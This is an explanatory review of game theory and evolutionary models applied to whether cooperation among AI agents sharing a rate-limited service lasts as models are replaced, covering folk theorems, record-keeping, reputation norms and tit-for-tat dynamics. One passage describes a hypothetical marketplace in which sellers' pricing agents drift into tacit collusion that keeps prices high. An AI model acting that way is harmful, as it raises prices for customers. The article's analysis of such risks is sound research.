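# Does cooperation among AI agents last as agents are replaced? Theory, experiments and observation

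## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act and respond to the results. People and companies increasingly run such agents on shared services, where one agent's use may leave less for others. Agents that meet repeatedly can come to cooperate: each gives up something so that the others gain more than it loses. That cooperation may or may not last once newer agents start replacing the old ones. Answers come from game theory, models of biological and cultural evolution, experiments with people and with language models, and the few records of deployed agents.

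A company might have two hundred employees, each with an assistant that sends requests to the same language-model service. OpenAI, for example, limits request rates per organisation and per project, not per user, so the assistants in one project share a single allowance. Failed requests also count, so an assistant that keeps retrying leaves less of the allowance for the others. The assistants might have settled into holding non-urgent work, such as indexing old files, until the evening, which lets urgent requests go through during the day. Any one assistant could serve its own user a little faster by sending everything immediately, and few people would notice. Every few months, though, some employees move to a newer model. After two years, would the assistants still hold non-urgent work until the evening?

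Providers have already faced this problem. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers in the summer of 2025 because some of them ran its Claude models around the clock in the background and strained capacity for everyone. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe what may happen without such limits. A team of agents shares a pool of credits that refills daily, no agent has a reason to conserve, and the pool runs out early, which also stalls the agents that used it modestly. They argue that voluntary restraint will not fix this, since an organisation that sets its agents to spare a shared resource soon loses out to others that do not. This prediction concerns many rounds of competition, and it may hold only in some conditions.

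The turnover in the example is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 (released in August 2025) in August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025) at the end of November 2026. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software lifespans. Users therefore change models roughly once a year if they keep each one until it is shut down, or every couple of months if they always want the newest.

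### Rounds and generations

The games have two time scales, rounds and generations. A round is one play of the game, which in the example could be one minute of the shared allowance. A generation is a stretch of play after which new agents replace some of the old ones. If a generation lasts three months, it contains about 130,000 one-minute rounds, and two years contain only eight generations. An agent can react to the others within a generation, for instance by holding back only as long as they do. Between generations the set of agents changes, and a newcomer may know nothing of what happened before.

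Turnover is the share of agents that newcomers replace, per round or per generation. If sixty of the two hundred employees switch models in a quarter, turnover is 30% per generation. Timing also matters. If five users switch each week, each newcomer joins a large majority that still keeps the evening habit. If everyone switches on the same day, no agent that followed the habit is left, and the habit can survive only in writing. This is close to what happens when a provider retires a popular model, because requests to a retired model fail.

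Three processes act between generations.

Selection makes strategies that earn more become more common, through imitation, adoption or replication. Users and developers select among deployed agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how they discard and replace agents according to performance after release. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old model and its replacement, and to compare outputs, latency and cost before they switch. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the allowance an assistant leaves for its neighbours, and an assistant that waits until the evening will look slow. Selection could therefore work against restraint without anybody intending it. If the company compared whole teams of assistants, selection would favour teams that share the allowance well, because they get more done.

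Mutation is a change in an agent's strategy that was not caused by the strategy's success. For example, an employee might drop the line about evening jobs while rewriting a prompt to make the assistant more polite, or a developer might train a successor that treats fewer tasks as non-urgent. Sometimes the provider forces the change. Anthropic removed the settings that control randomness in its models' output from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and tells developers to steer behaviour with prompts instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that developers can rewrite and recombine an agent's software components almost arbitrarily. So a mutation among AI agents need not be the small copying error that the word suggests in biology.

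Transmission is the passing on of strategies, which here happens mostly when successors read what their predecessors left. Not everything an agent has acquired can pass this way. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data, so any habit that exists only in such a version is lost. Prompts last longer, as do records, meaning stored information about past conduct that later agents can read, such as logs, ratings or shared pages. Experimenters also build transmission into their designs, for example by letting new language-model agents inherit the strategies of successful predecessors.

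### The games

Nearly all the theory, and most of the experiments, use a handful of simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. To defect is to withhold the costly action for private gain. The payoffs used in every worked example from here on are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
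| **Agent cooperates** | 3 (other gets 3) | 0 (other gets 5) |
| **Agent defects** | 5 (other gets 0) | 1 (other gets 1) |

In any single round, an agent scores more by defecting. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet two agents that both cooperate get 3 points each, while two that both defect get only 1 each. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and raises the other's score by 3. If the other defects, it gives up 1 point and raises the other's score by 4. Steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other, because each agent gets 6 points over two rounds instead of 5.

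An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can earn more by changing its own strategy alone. If the two agents play a single round, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A match is a series of rounds between the same two agents. If the chance that a match continues after any round is 0.9, round *n* takes place with probability 0.9 to the power *n* − 1, and the expected length is the sum of these probabilities, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds. Over ten rounds, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two that always defect earn 10 each. Neither agent ever knows that it has reached the last round, and a match that has run for thirty rounds will on average run for nine more. A strategy in such a match is a rule that gives an agent's move after any history of play. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move.

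In the donor game, one agent can give up some points, say 1, so that another gains more, say 3. The recipient may never have the chance to reciprocate, in which case any return has to come from a third agent that knows how the donor behaved.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how many of its points to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. With four agents and a multiplier of 1.6, each point contributed returns 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so each agent earns the most by keeping its points while the others contribute.

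In the common-pool resource game, agents harvest from a stock that regrows, such as the fish in a lake. Agents cannot harvest what others have already taken, and heavy harvesting also slows the regrowth. A new generation therefore inherits the lake as its predecessors left it, along with any rules about fishing. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) presents a version for language models in which the rules are expressed in words. Agents start with beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" and vote on a norm for the community.

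The company's shared allowance most resembles the lake, except that it refills every minute however much the assistants use. Overuse in one round therefore does no lasting damage to the allowance itself.

Sharing capacity can also raise a problem that involves no sacrifice. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents decide separately each round whether to request one unit of a resource with fixed capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) give sixteen agents one job each and a choice between two servers that can handle only a few jobs per round. If eight agents choose a server that can take six jobs, a ninth would have a six-in-nine chance of service there but would be certain of service at the other server, which is idle. Self-interest and the common good align here, but the agents lack a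 way to spread out.

A rule that sent half of the assistants to each server would be a convention, which agents follow because others do, although another rule would have worked as well. Driving on the left or on the right is the standard example. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a population follow and expect others to follow, often with sanctions behind it. The evening habit becomes a norm once the assistants expect it of each other and, say, put an offender's requests at the back of the queue. Conventions and norms should fare differently when agents are replaced. A newcomer that sees which convention the others follow has its own reason to adopt it, but it has a reason to break a norm that requires it to give something up, unless breaking the norm would leave it worse off.

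One limitation of all these games is that the experimenter sets the payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score attached to either aim. On this view, the norms that arise among many such agents cannot be inferred from a payoff structure. The objection is strongest for behaviour within a generation, where an agent with no score has nothing obvious to maximise. It is weaker between generations, because users compare results and switch agents, so something like a payoff determines which agents remain even if no agent computes one.

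### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers call cooperation stable in three different senses, and a population can pass one test while failing another.

The most familiar sense is the equilibrium just defined, in which no agent gains by deviating while the rest continue as before. It concerns the choices of a fixed set of agents and does not cover how they reached the equilibrium or what happens when several of them change at once.

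Biologists ask instead whether a rare strategy can spread. Let E(A, B) be what an agent playing A earns against one playing B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, either E(A, A) is greater than E(B, A), or the two are equal and E(A, B) is greater than E(B, B). While B is rare, almost every opponent plays A, so earnings against B matter only if both strategies earn the same against A. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, since a defector earns 1 against defectors and a lone cooperator earns 0. The second condition makes this test stricter than equilibrium. If B earns exactly as much as A, no agent has a reason to switch to B, but nothing keeps B out either. Tit-for-tat fails the test for this reason, because agents that always cooperate earn just as much in a population of tit-for-tat players.

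The remaining sense concerns the long run. If mutation never stops, a population will eventually leave almost any state, so what matters is where it spends most of its time. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mutation becomes very rare. If only one state qualifies, the population spends nearly all its time in it. A population might cooperate for ninety generations, collapse for ten and recover, over and over. Rare strategies do invade it, yet it is cooperative nine tenths of the time. How reassuring that is depends on the time horizon. The company with the shared allowance goes through eight generations in two years, and it cannot learn from a long-run average whether the collapse will fall within those eight.

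### Cooperation at others' expense

None of these definitions requires cooperation to benefit anyone outside the game. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects cooperate by keeping silent, and the police are worse off for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical online marketplace where several sellers each deploy an agent to set prices, with orders to maximise that seller's margin. Nobody tells the agents to collude. Over many adjustments, the agents come to set prices on the basis that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level.

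Each sales agent cooperates in the sense used here, because it gives up the extra sales that undercutting would bring, and the other sellers gain more than it loses. Customers pay higher prices as a result, but the payoff table doesn't include their losses. They would be better off if the next generation of sales agents started undercutting again.

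## Repeated games whose players are replaced

Suppose every agent does whatever earns it the most points over the rounds it still expects to play. It will then cooperate only if defecting would lose it more points later than it gains now. How many points it would lose depends on how the other agents react and, once agents start being replaced, on how much their successors know.

Under the simplest threat, two agents cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect in every later round. Let δ be the probability that the match continues after any given round. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. One that defects gets 5 points immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating yields at least as many points as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.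 At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 points and defecting yields 14. The threat is credible because an agent that expects its partner to defect forever can do no better than defect as well.

### When a newcomer takes the partner's place

Now a newcomer replaces the partner with probability *q* after each round. The newcomer knows nothing about earlier rounds and starts by cooperating. A defector still gains 2 extra points and then loses 2 points per round to punishment, but the punishment lasts only while the match continues and the same partner remains. Both conditions hold from one round to the next with probability *k* = 0.9(1 − *q*). The expected loss from punishment is therefore 2(*k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = 2*k*/(1 − *k*), which is at least 2 when *k* is at least 1/2. So cooperation requires 0.9(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2, or *q* ≤ 4/9.

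This limit is lenient, because a newcomer would have to replace the partner in almost every second round to break it. In the company with the shared allowance, 30% of the assistants are replaced in a quarter, which lasts about 130,000 rounds, so *q* is roughly two in a million. Even if two agents met only once a quarter, *q* would be 0.3, still under the limit. The limit is stricter if the agent may itself be replaced with the same probability and cares only about points that it earns itself. The condition is then 0.9(1 − *q*)² ≥ 1/2, so *q* may not exceed about 0.25.

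If the partner's successor inherits the record and goes on punishing, the first limit disappears. The punishment then lasts as long as the match does, so the condition is again 0.9 ≥ 1/2 and does not depend on *q*. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006) state the general version in *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*. If all agents can see the full history, and each values its successors' payoffs as an immortal player would value its own future payoffs, the game has the same equilibria as one without turnover. This holds for any pattern of replacement in which every agent has a successor. An assistant that serves the same employee before and after a change of model may come close to this, because the employee's interests continue.

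A full, shared history is a strong assumption, though. Anderlini and colleagues also study agents that live for one round and learn about the past only from a private message from their predecessor. If the agents care enough about their successors, nearly every feasible average payoff can arise in equilibrium in a wide class of games, including a prisoner's dilemma with three or more players. Some of these equilibria leave agents worse off than they could guarantee themselves in a single round. They exist because successors can start with mismatched beliefs about the past, which their predecessors have no way to correct in equilibrium. This is a reason to prefer a log that everyone can read to private hand-over notes, although the theorem doesn't show that such outcomes are likely.

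### Known retirement dates

If an agent always has a 0.9 chance of playing another round, it never knows which round will be its last, but providers announce months ahead when they will shut a model down. Suppose that each agent plays exactly twenty rounds, ten with an older partner and then ten with a younger one. In its twentieth round, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it defects. If its partner will defect in that round too, the agent also has no future cooperation to lose in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to all ten rounds that the two play together.

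Cooperation can last if the older agent still has something to lose. Under one such rule, both agents cooperate for nine rounds, and in the tenth the younger one cooperates while the older one defects. If the older agent defects one round early, the younger one also defects in the tenth round, and the older one gets 5 + 1 = 6 points from its last two rounds instead of 3 + 5 = 8. If the older agent has kept to the rule, the younger one loses 1 point by cooperating in the tenth round. But if it defected, its next partner would defect for ten rounds, and it would earn 10 points in the second half of its life instead of 32. Over a whole life, each agent earns 59 points under this rule, compared with 20 if everyone always defects.

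The rule works only if the newcomer knows whether its partner gave the gift to the agent that has just retired. If newcomers don't know this, the younger agent keeps its point, the older one has nothing to lose, and cooperation unravels as before. So a fixed retirement date makes inherited records more important than the lenient limit of 4/9 suggests.

Economists worked out this theory for firms and other organisations that outlive their members. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite careers cooperate more in an organisation with no end date, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that overlapping generations can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if players live long enough and overlap for long enough.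 Turnover helps in one respect, because agents who lose out by punishing a defector may need a reward, and delaying that reward until the defector has retired prevents the defector from sharing it.

Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, reached similar results. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, explain that these proofs generally first make lives long enough and then make players patient enough. The proofs are therefore of little help in understanding agents that overlap for only a few rounds. Holding lifespan and patience fixed, Kim and Morooka find that longer overlaps widen the range of average payoffs players can reach, because players of different ages can trade points now for points later. This finding does not establish which of those payoffs are equilibria.

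### Strangers

An agent in a large population may rarely meet the same partner twice, so the victim of a defection can do little about it alone. Kandori, in another paper of 1992, and Glenn Ellison in 1994 showed that the population can still enforce cooperation without any records. Every agent starts by cooperating and switches to defection once it has seen a defection, so a single defection spreads. If 200 agents meet in random pairs, the number of defectors at first nearly doubles each round, and almost all of them are defecting after about ten rounds. A patient agent will not defect first, because its own partners would soon be defecting too. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) reviews this work.

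A single mistake starts the same epidemic of defection. To fix this, Ellison let the agents restart cooperation from time to time on a public random signal. This works for rare, independent mistakes in a population of a given size, but not for a fixed error rate as the population grows. A small share of agents that always defect does more damage. If each agent has a fixed chance, however small, of being such a defector, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fall almost to the level of mutual defection, no matter how patient the other agents are. This is because the number of committed defectors varies by chance, so an ordinary agent that imitates them barely changes what the rest of the population sees. A population with steady turnover will probably keep receiving such defectors, since a single badly written prompt can produce one.

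Recognising partners helps if each pair meets often, because each pair can then sustain cooperation through its own threat of permanent punishment. If pairs meet rarely, recognition alone is not enough, but Wolitzky describes a model in which cooperation becomes possible again when partners tell each other what they think of everyone else. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in language models, whose cooperation in repeated games fell drastically when their partners varied.

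Cooperation over the shared allowance is even harder to sustain if the assistants can see only how much of it is left, because the requests of 199 others hide whether any one assistant held back. Wolitzky reports that when agents can only punish the whole group for a bad total, the patience they need grows almost exponentially with group size. A log of each assistant's use removes most of this difficulty, and checking a random sample of assistants each round can be enough if the sample is large and the agents are patient.

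### What a record must contain

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) model a very large population in which a constant share of players leaves each round and newcomers with blank records replace them. Partners meet at random and see only each other's records. Clark and his coauthors ask which records can support cooperation in a steady state, where the mix of records no longer changes.

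With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a log of each agent's own actions can't support cooperation in an equilibrium where every agent would strictly lose by deviating. Let *x* be the number of future points that an agent loses when its record shows one more defection. Defecting against a cooperator brings 2 extra points, so *x* must be at least 2 to prevent it. Agents must also be willing to punish by defecting against a partner that is about to defect. That brings only 1 extra point, so *x* can be at most 1. Both kinds of defection look the same in the log, so a single *x* would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible.

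Adding the partner's action in the same round to each agent's record is enough. Wolitzky gives a simple rule for a world without errors. An agent is in good standing if each of its past rounds ended with both agents cooperating or both defecting. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and every other pair defects. An agent loses its standing if it exploits a cooperator or cooperates with an offender, so punishing offenders is now in its own interest. Clark and colleagues show that a population with records of this type can support full cooperation in the limit of long lives and little noise. The result doesn't guarantee full cooperation at a given error rate of, say, 5%.

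With other payoffs, a record of each agent's own actions can be enough to sustain cooperation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, analyse a rule under which two agents cooperate only if both have fewer than *K* defections on record. The rule works only if an agent gains little by exploiting a cooperator and loses a lot by being exploited. If the exploiter gets 4 points instead of 5 and its victim loses 4 points instead of getting 0, at most 5/7 of the population (about 71%) cooperates under this rule in the limit of long lives and little noise. More complicated rules can bring cooperation close to 100% for some payoffs. Under these rules, some agents with defections on record cooperate even with partners that will defect, which limits how many agents end up in permanent bad standing.

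Recording errors make *K* hard to choose. If the system wrongly records 2% of cooperative moves as defections, even agents that always cooperate accumulate false marks, so for any fixed *K*, nearly all the members of a very long-lived population would end up with bad records. Newcomers with blank records offset this, so some turnover keeps the system working. If *K* is too high, agents with clean records can defect several times before their records turn bad. The records agents start with can also affect how much they cooperate later. In one example, with an average life of five rounds and an error rate of 2%, Clark and colleagues find a single steady state if one recorded defection makes a record bad, and three if it takes two. In the second case, the same agents following the same rule can settle at high or low cooperation.

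Designers can avoid much of this by giving agents another way to punish. If an agent can refuse to deal with a partner instead of defecting against it, a log of each agent's own actions is enough. No agent wants to refuse a partner that is about to cooperate, so those who read the log never have to tell justified refusals from selfish ones.

Deleting records removes the incentive that they create. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies agents that play twice, once when young with an old partner and once when old with a young one. Some agents are honest and cooperate with any partner that has a clean record. The rest are strategic. They always defect when old, but may cooperate when young, because their next partner will see whether they exploited a cooperator. If the payoff from exploiting a cooperator is three times that from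 mutual cooperation and 60% of agents are honest, there are two stable outcomes in which either all strategic young agents cooperate or none do, depending on what they expect of each other. If the system always clears bad marks before the next match, every strategic agent defects. A change of model that wipes the logs would have the same effect. According to *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), agents that can erase their own records can still sustain some cooperation in games with payoffs like those used here, if their expected lives are neither too short nor too long.

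### Reputation rules

Evolutionary biologists have studied much the same problem in the donor game, where a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*. They call it indirect reciprocity when agents help those who have helped others. The simplest rule is image scoring, which *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* traces to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Helping improves an agent's score, refusing worsens it, and agents refuse to help partners they know have bad scores.

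Let *q* now stand for the chance that a donor knows its partner's score, and suppose that donors who don't know it help. If all agents follow the rule, each gives once and receives once on average over two turns, and earns *b* − *c*. An agent that never helps receives help only from donors who don't know its score, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Following the rule earns more if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *qb* > *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, donors must know the score more than a third of the time. Turnover lowers *q* unless newcomers can look up the scores of the agents already there.

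This condition compares image scorers only with agents that never help, and leaves out agents that help everyone. Those agents are second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave it to others to punish agents that don't. Under image scoring, refusing to help an offender lowers the refuser's own score, so an agent that helps everyone scores better than one that follows the rule. Clark and colleagues point out that a partner's score doesn't affect an agent's own future, so the agent has no strict reason to discriminate. As agents that help everyone become more common, agents that never help receive help more often. Later models confirmed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help when they intended to.

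Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that do better. They considered every rule that judges a donor as good or bad from its action, its reputation and its partner's reputation. These three can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to judge. There are also 2⁴ = 16 ways to act on the two reputations, which makes 4,096 candidates. Only eight sustain cooperation and resist both unconditional defectors and any other rare strategy, as *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* recounts. All eight agree on the main points: good agents that help each other stay good, refusing a good partner makes an agent bad, a good agent can refuse a bad one and stay good, and a bad agent can recover by helping a good one.

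The rules differ, for example, in how they judge an agent that helps a bad partner. Stern judging labels the helper bad, so second-order free riders lose their reputation as soon as they help an offender. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this rule emerged in simulations of competing groups. Other rules, which *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* also describes, treat both helping and refusing a bad partner as good.

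The eight rules assume that everyone agrees on who is good. When agents judge for themselves from noisy observations, the rules sustain cooperation less well, according to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. Suppose that agent A has misread one move and thinks C is bad, while B thinks C is good. A refuses to help C. B sees this, decides that A is bad, and refuses to help A. Anyone who thinks well of A now has a reason to think badly of B. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how populations can split in this way into groups that hardly cooperate with each other, and proposes graded scores in place of a simple good or bad. A common record prevents the disagreement, and a newcomer can read it on arrival instead of forming two hundred opinions of its own.

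### Cheap new identities

All these records fail if an agent can abandon a bad record and return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, and Wolitzky summarises their argument. No punishment can leave an agent worse off than a newcomer, because the agent can always become one. If the others trust newcomers fully, an agent can earn 5 points every round by defecting and then re-registering each time.

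Newcomers must therefore start at a disadvantage. One solution is for them to pay dues, which means that a newcomer cooperates in its first round while its established partner defects, so it gets 0 points instead of 3. In a population where nearly everyone is established, an agent that stays for another round with probability 0.9 gains 2 points if it defects and comes back under a new name, but loses an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points in the next round. The dues therefore deter it, and would do so even if established agents defected against newcomers only three quarters of the time. However, honest newcomers lose points too. An agent that stays for ten rounds on average gives up 3 of its 30 expected points, and this share is larger when agents stay for less time. Friedman and Resnick showed that if mistakes happen, some loss of this kind is unavoidable however patient the agents are.

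A similar problem arises when players can leave a partner and find a new one who has no record of their past behaviour. In a model Wolitzky presents, new partners both defect for a while before they start to cooperate, so a player who exploits one partner and moves on must go through this period of defection again. With the payoffs used here and a survival probability of 0.9, two rounds of initial defection are enough to deter such exploitation, but one is not.

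The effect of replacing the company's assistants depends largely on whether the record of past behavior is attached to the employee's account or to the model. If it is attached to the account, a new model inherits its predecessor's standing, so it does not have to earn trust as a newcomer and cannot escape a punishment. If each new model registers as a new user, every upgrade cancels any punishment still due, which gives the other assistants good reason to distrust new models.

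## How a cooperative strategy is invaded

The agents considered so far looked ahead, and cooperated only if defecting would have lost them more later than it gained them immediately. Suppose instead that each agent has a fixed strategy, and that strategies with higher payoffs become more common, for example because users copy the prompts of assistants that do well. A cooperative strategy then lasts only if no other strategy can displace it.

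For a very large population, the replicator equation describes this process. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of agents that play strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and *f̄* the average payoff of all agents. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so new strategies can come only from mutation.

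With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten expected rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each and two defectors earn 10 each. A defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only in the first round, so when they meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. If half of the population plays tit-for-tat and half defects, tit-for-tat earns 19.5 on average and defection earns 12, so tit-for-tat spreads. It spreads whenever its share of the population, *x*, satisfies 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) > 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), which is true for any share above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that share it dies out.

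### Tit-for-tat's claim to stability

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. The first had 14 entries and the second had 63 (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won both times, even though entrants to the second tournament knew the result of the first and tried to improve on it. It never scores more than its partner in a match, but it won the tournaments because it got so many different partners to cooperate.

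In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that tit-for-tat is also evolutionarily stable if matches are likely enough to continue. They showed that no strategy can score more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself does, unless one of two particular strategies can. One always defects, and in this game it can't score more if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. The other alternates between defecting and cooperating, and it can't score more if that chance is at least 2/3. When the chance is 0.9, the alternating strategy earns about 26 points against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself.

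In a population of tit-for-tat players, no strategy earns more than tit-for-tat, but some earn exactly as much. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that every pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, can be invaded when the future matters enough. Agents that cooperate with each other and never make mistakes never see a defection, so how they would react to one doesn't affect their payoffs. A strategy that would react differently can therefore persist among them, earning the same payoff, until a third strategy arrives that defects and the different reactions lead to different payoffs.

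Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Among tit-for-tat players it cooperates in every round and earns 30 points, as they do. Suppose mutation keeps producing a few agents that play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit-for-tat and these agents take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns about 24 points. Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the first defection and earns 27, so it becomes more common relative to tit-for-tat.

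### From cooperation to defection and back

Agents that always cooperate are a more dangerous addition, because defectors can exploit them in every round. The table gives the points that each strategy expects from a match:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
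| **Defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

While there are no defectors, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so their shares change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. If unconditional cooperators make up a share *y* of the population, a rare defector earns 14(1 − *y*) + 50*y* points on average, and everyone else earns 30. The defector does better once *y* exceeds 4/9. Defectors therefore can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players on their own, but they can invade after a neutral mutant, such as unconditional cooperation, has become common enough. García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

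Defectors can start to spread once unconditional cooperators pass 4/9 of the population, but they may still die out. They hurt unconditional cooperators more than tit-for-tat players, so as they spread, they have fewer unconditional cooperators to exploit. Solving the replicator equation for these payoffs, starting with a few defectors, gives three possible outcomes. If unconditional cooperators start at 50%, defectors die out without reaching 3% of the population, and unconditional cooperators end at about 38%. If unconditional cooperators start at 80%, defectors climb to nearly four fifths of the population before tit-for-tat recovers and drives them out. Defectors take over for good only if unconditional cooperators start above 8/9.

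Frequent small outbreaks of defectors therefore protect the population from a larger one, because each cuts back the unconditional cooperators. If defectors appear rarely, unconditional cooperators may drift past 8/9 before the next defector appears.

Cooperation can spread in a population of defectors, but with difficulty. A single tit-for-tat player among 200 agents scores 9 points per match while the defectors score about 10, and it takes about a dozen tit-for-tat players for the strategy to outscore defection. In a finite population, chance can sometimes produce that many. García and van Veelen also describe a route through a neutral strategy, suspicious tit-for-tat. It always defects when it meets defectors or its own kind, so it scores the same as a defector and can become more common by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can get suspicious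 tit-for-tat to cooperate from the second round on. With the payoffs used here, this strategy can spread from a single agent once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10% of the population.

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) modelled finite populations with continuing mutation and found that they cycle from defection to tit-for-tat, to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. A population can still spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though defection is the only one of the three strategies that scores strictly higher against itself than either of the others scores against it.

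García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that such cycles do not depend on these three strategies. Their theorem covers all deterministic strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length, if the future matters enough. At any equilibrium, some neutral mutant can make it possible for another strategy to invade that could not have invaded alone. Some of these invasions increase cooperation and others reduce it.

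Their simulations gave similar results. The strategies were small programs of unlimited size, matches lasted four rounds on average, and one agent in 10,000 mutated per generation. In populations of more than 500 agents, indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies will not end the cycles, and that how agents find new strategies matters more. If so, replacing assistants with more capable ones would not by itself make their cooperation last. But the theorem shows only that a path out exists. The right mutants may take thousands of generations to appear in the right order, far more than the company with the shared allowance will see.

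### When agents make mistakes

All the results since Boyd and Lorberbaum's depend on neutral mutants, and mistakes change which strategies are neutral. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake happens. Imhof and colleagues calculate that in an endless match with rare mistakes, all four outcomes of a round become equally common. Each player then averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round, instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes.

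Mistakes also speed up the loss of tit-for-tat. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so it still earns almost 3 points per round with a tit-for-tat player. This is more than two tit-for-tat players earn with each other when they make mistakes, so selection carries a tit-for-tat population towards unconditional cooperation, which it could reach only by drift without mistakes. Imhof and colleagues found in their 2007 paper that a large population with only these three strategies spends almost all its time at defection when there are mistakes and mutation is very rare. Their 2005 paper had found that the same three strategies can leave a population almost always at tit-for-tat.

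Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed two remedies in the early 1990s. One, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation but forgives a share *q* of defections, so retaliation after a mistake soon ends. An agent that forgives too often can be exploited. In the donor game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, an agent that always defects gets an average of 3*q* points per round from a generous partner, while two cooperators get 2 each. Defectors therefore gain nothing if *q* is at most 2/3. However, when no defectors are around, generous players do no better than unconditional cooperators, so *q* can drift above this limit.

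Win-stay, lose-shift deals with both problems. An agent using it repeats its last move if it got one of the two higher payoffs and changes it otherwise. Suppose two such agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake. It gets 5 points and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both now get 1 point, so both switch, and they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that defects by mistake keeps defecting, because it keeps getting 5 points. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than the agents around them and cannot spread by drift.

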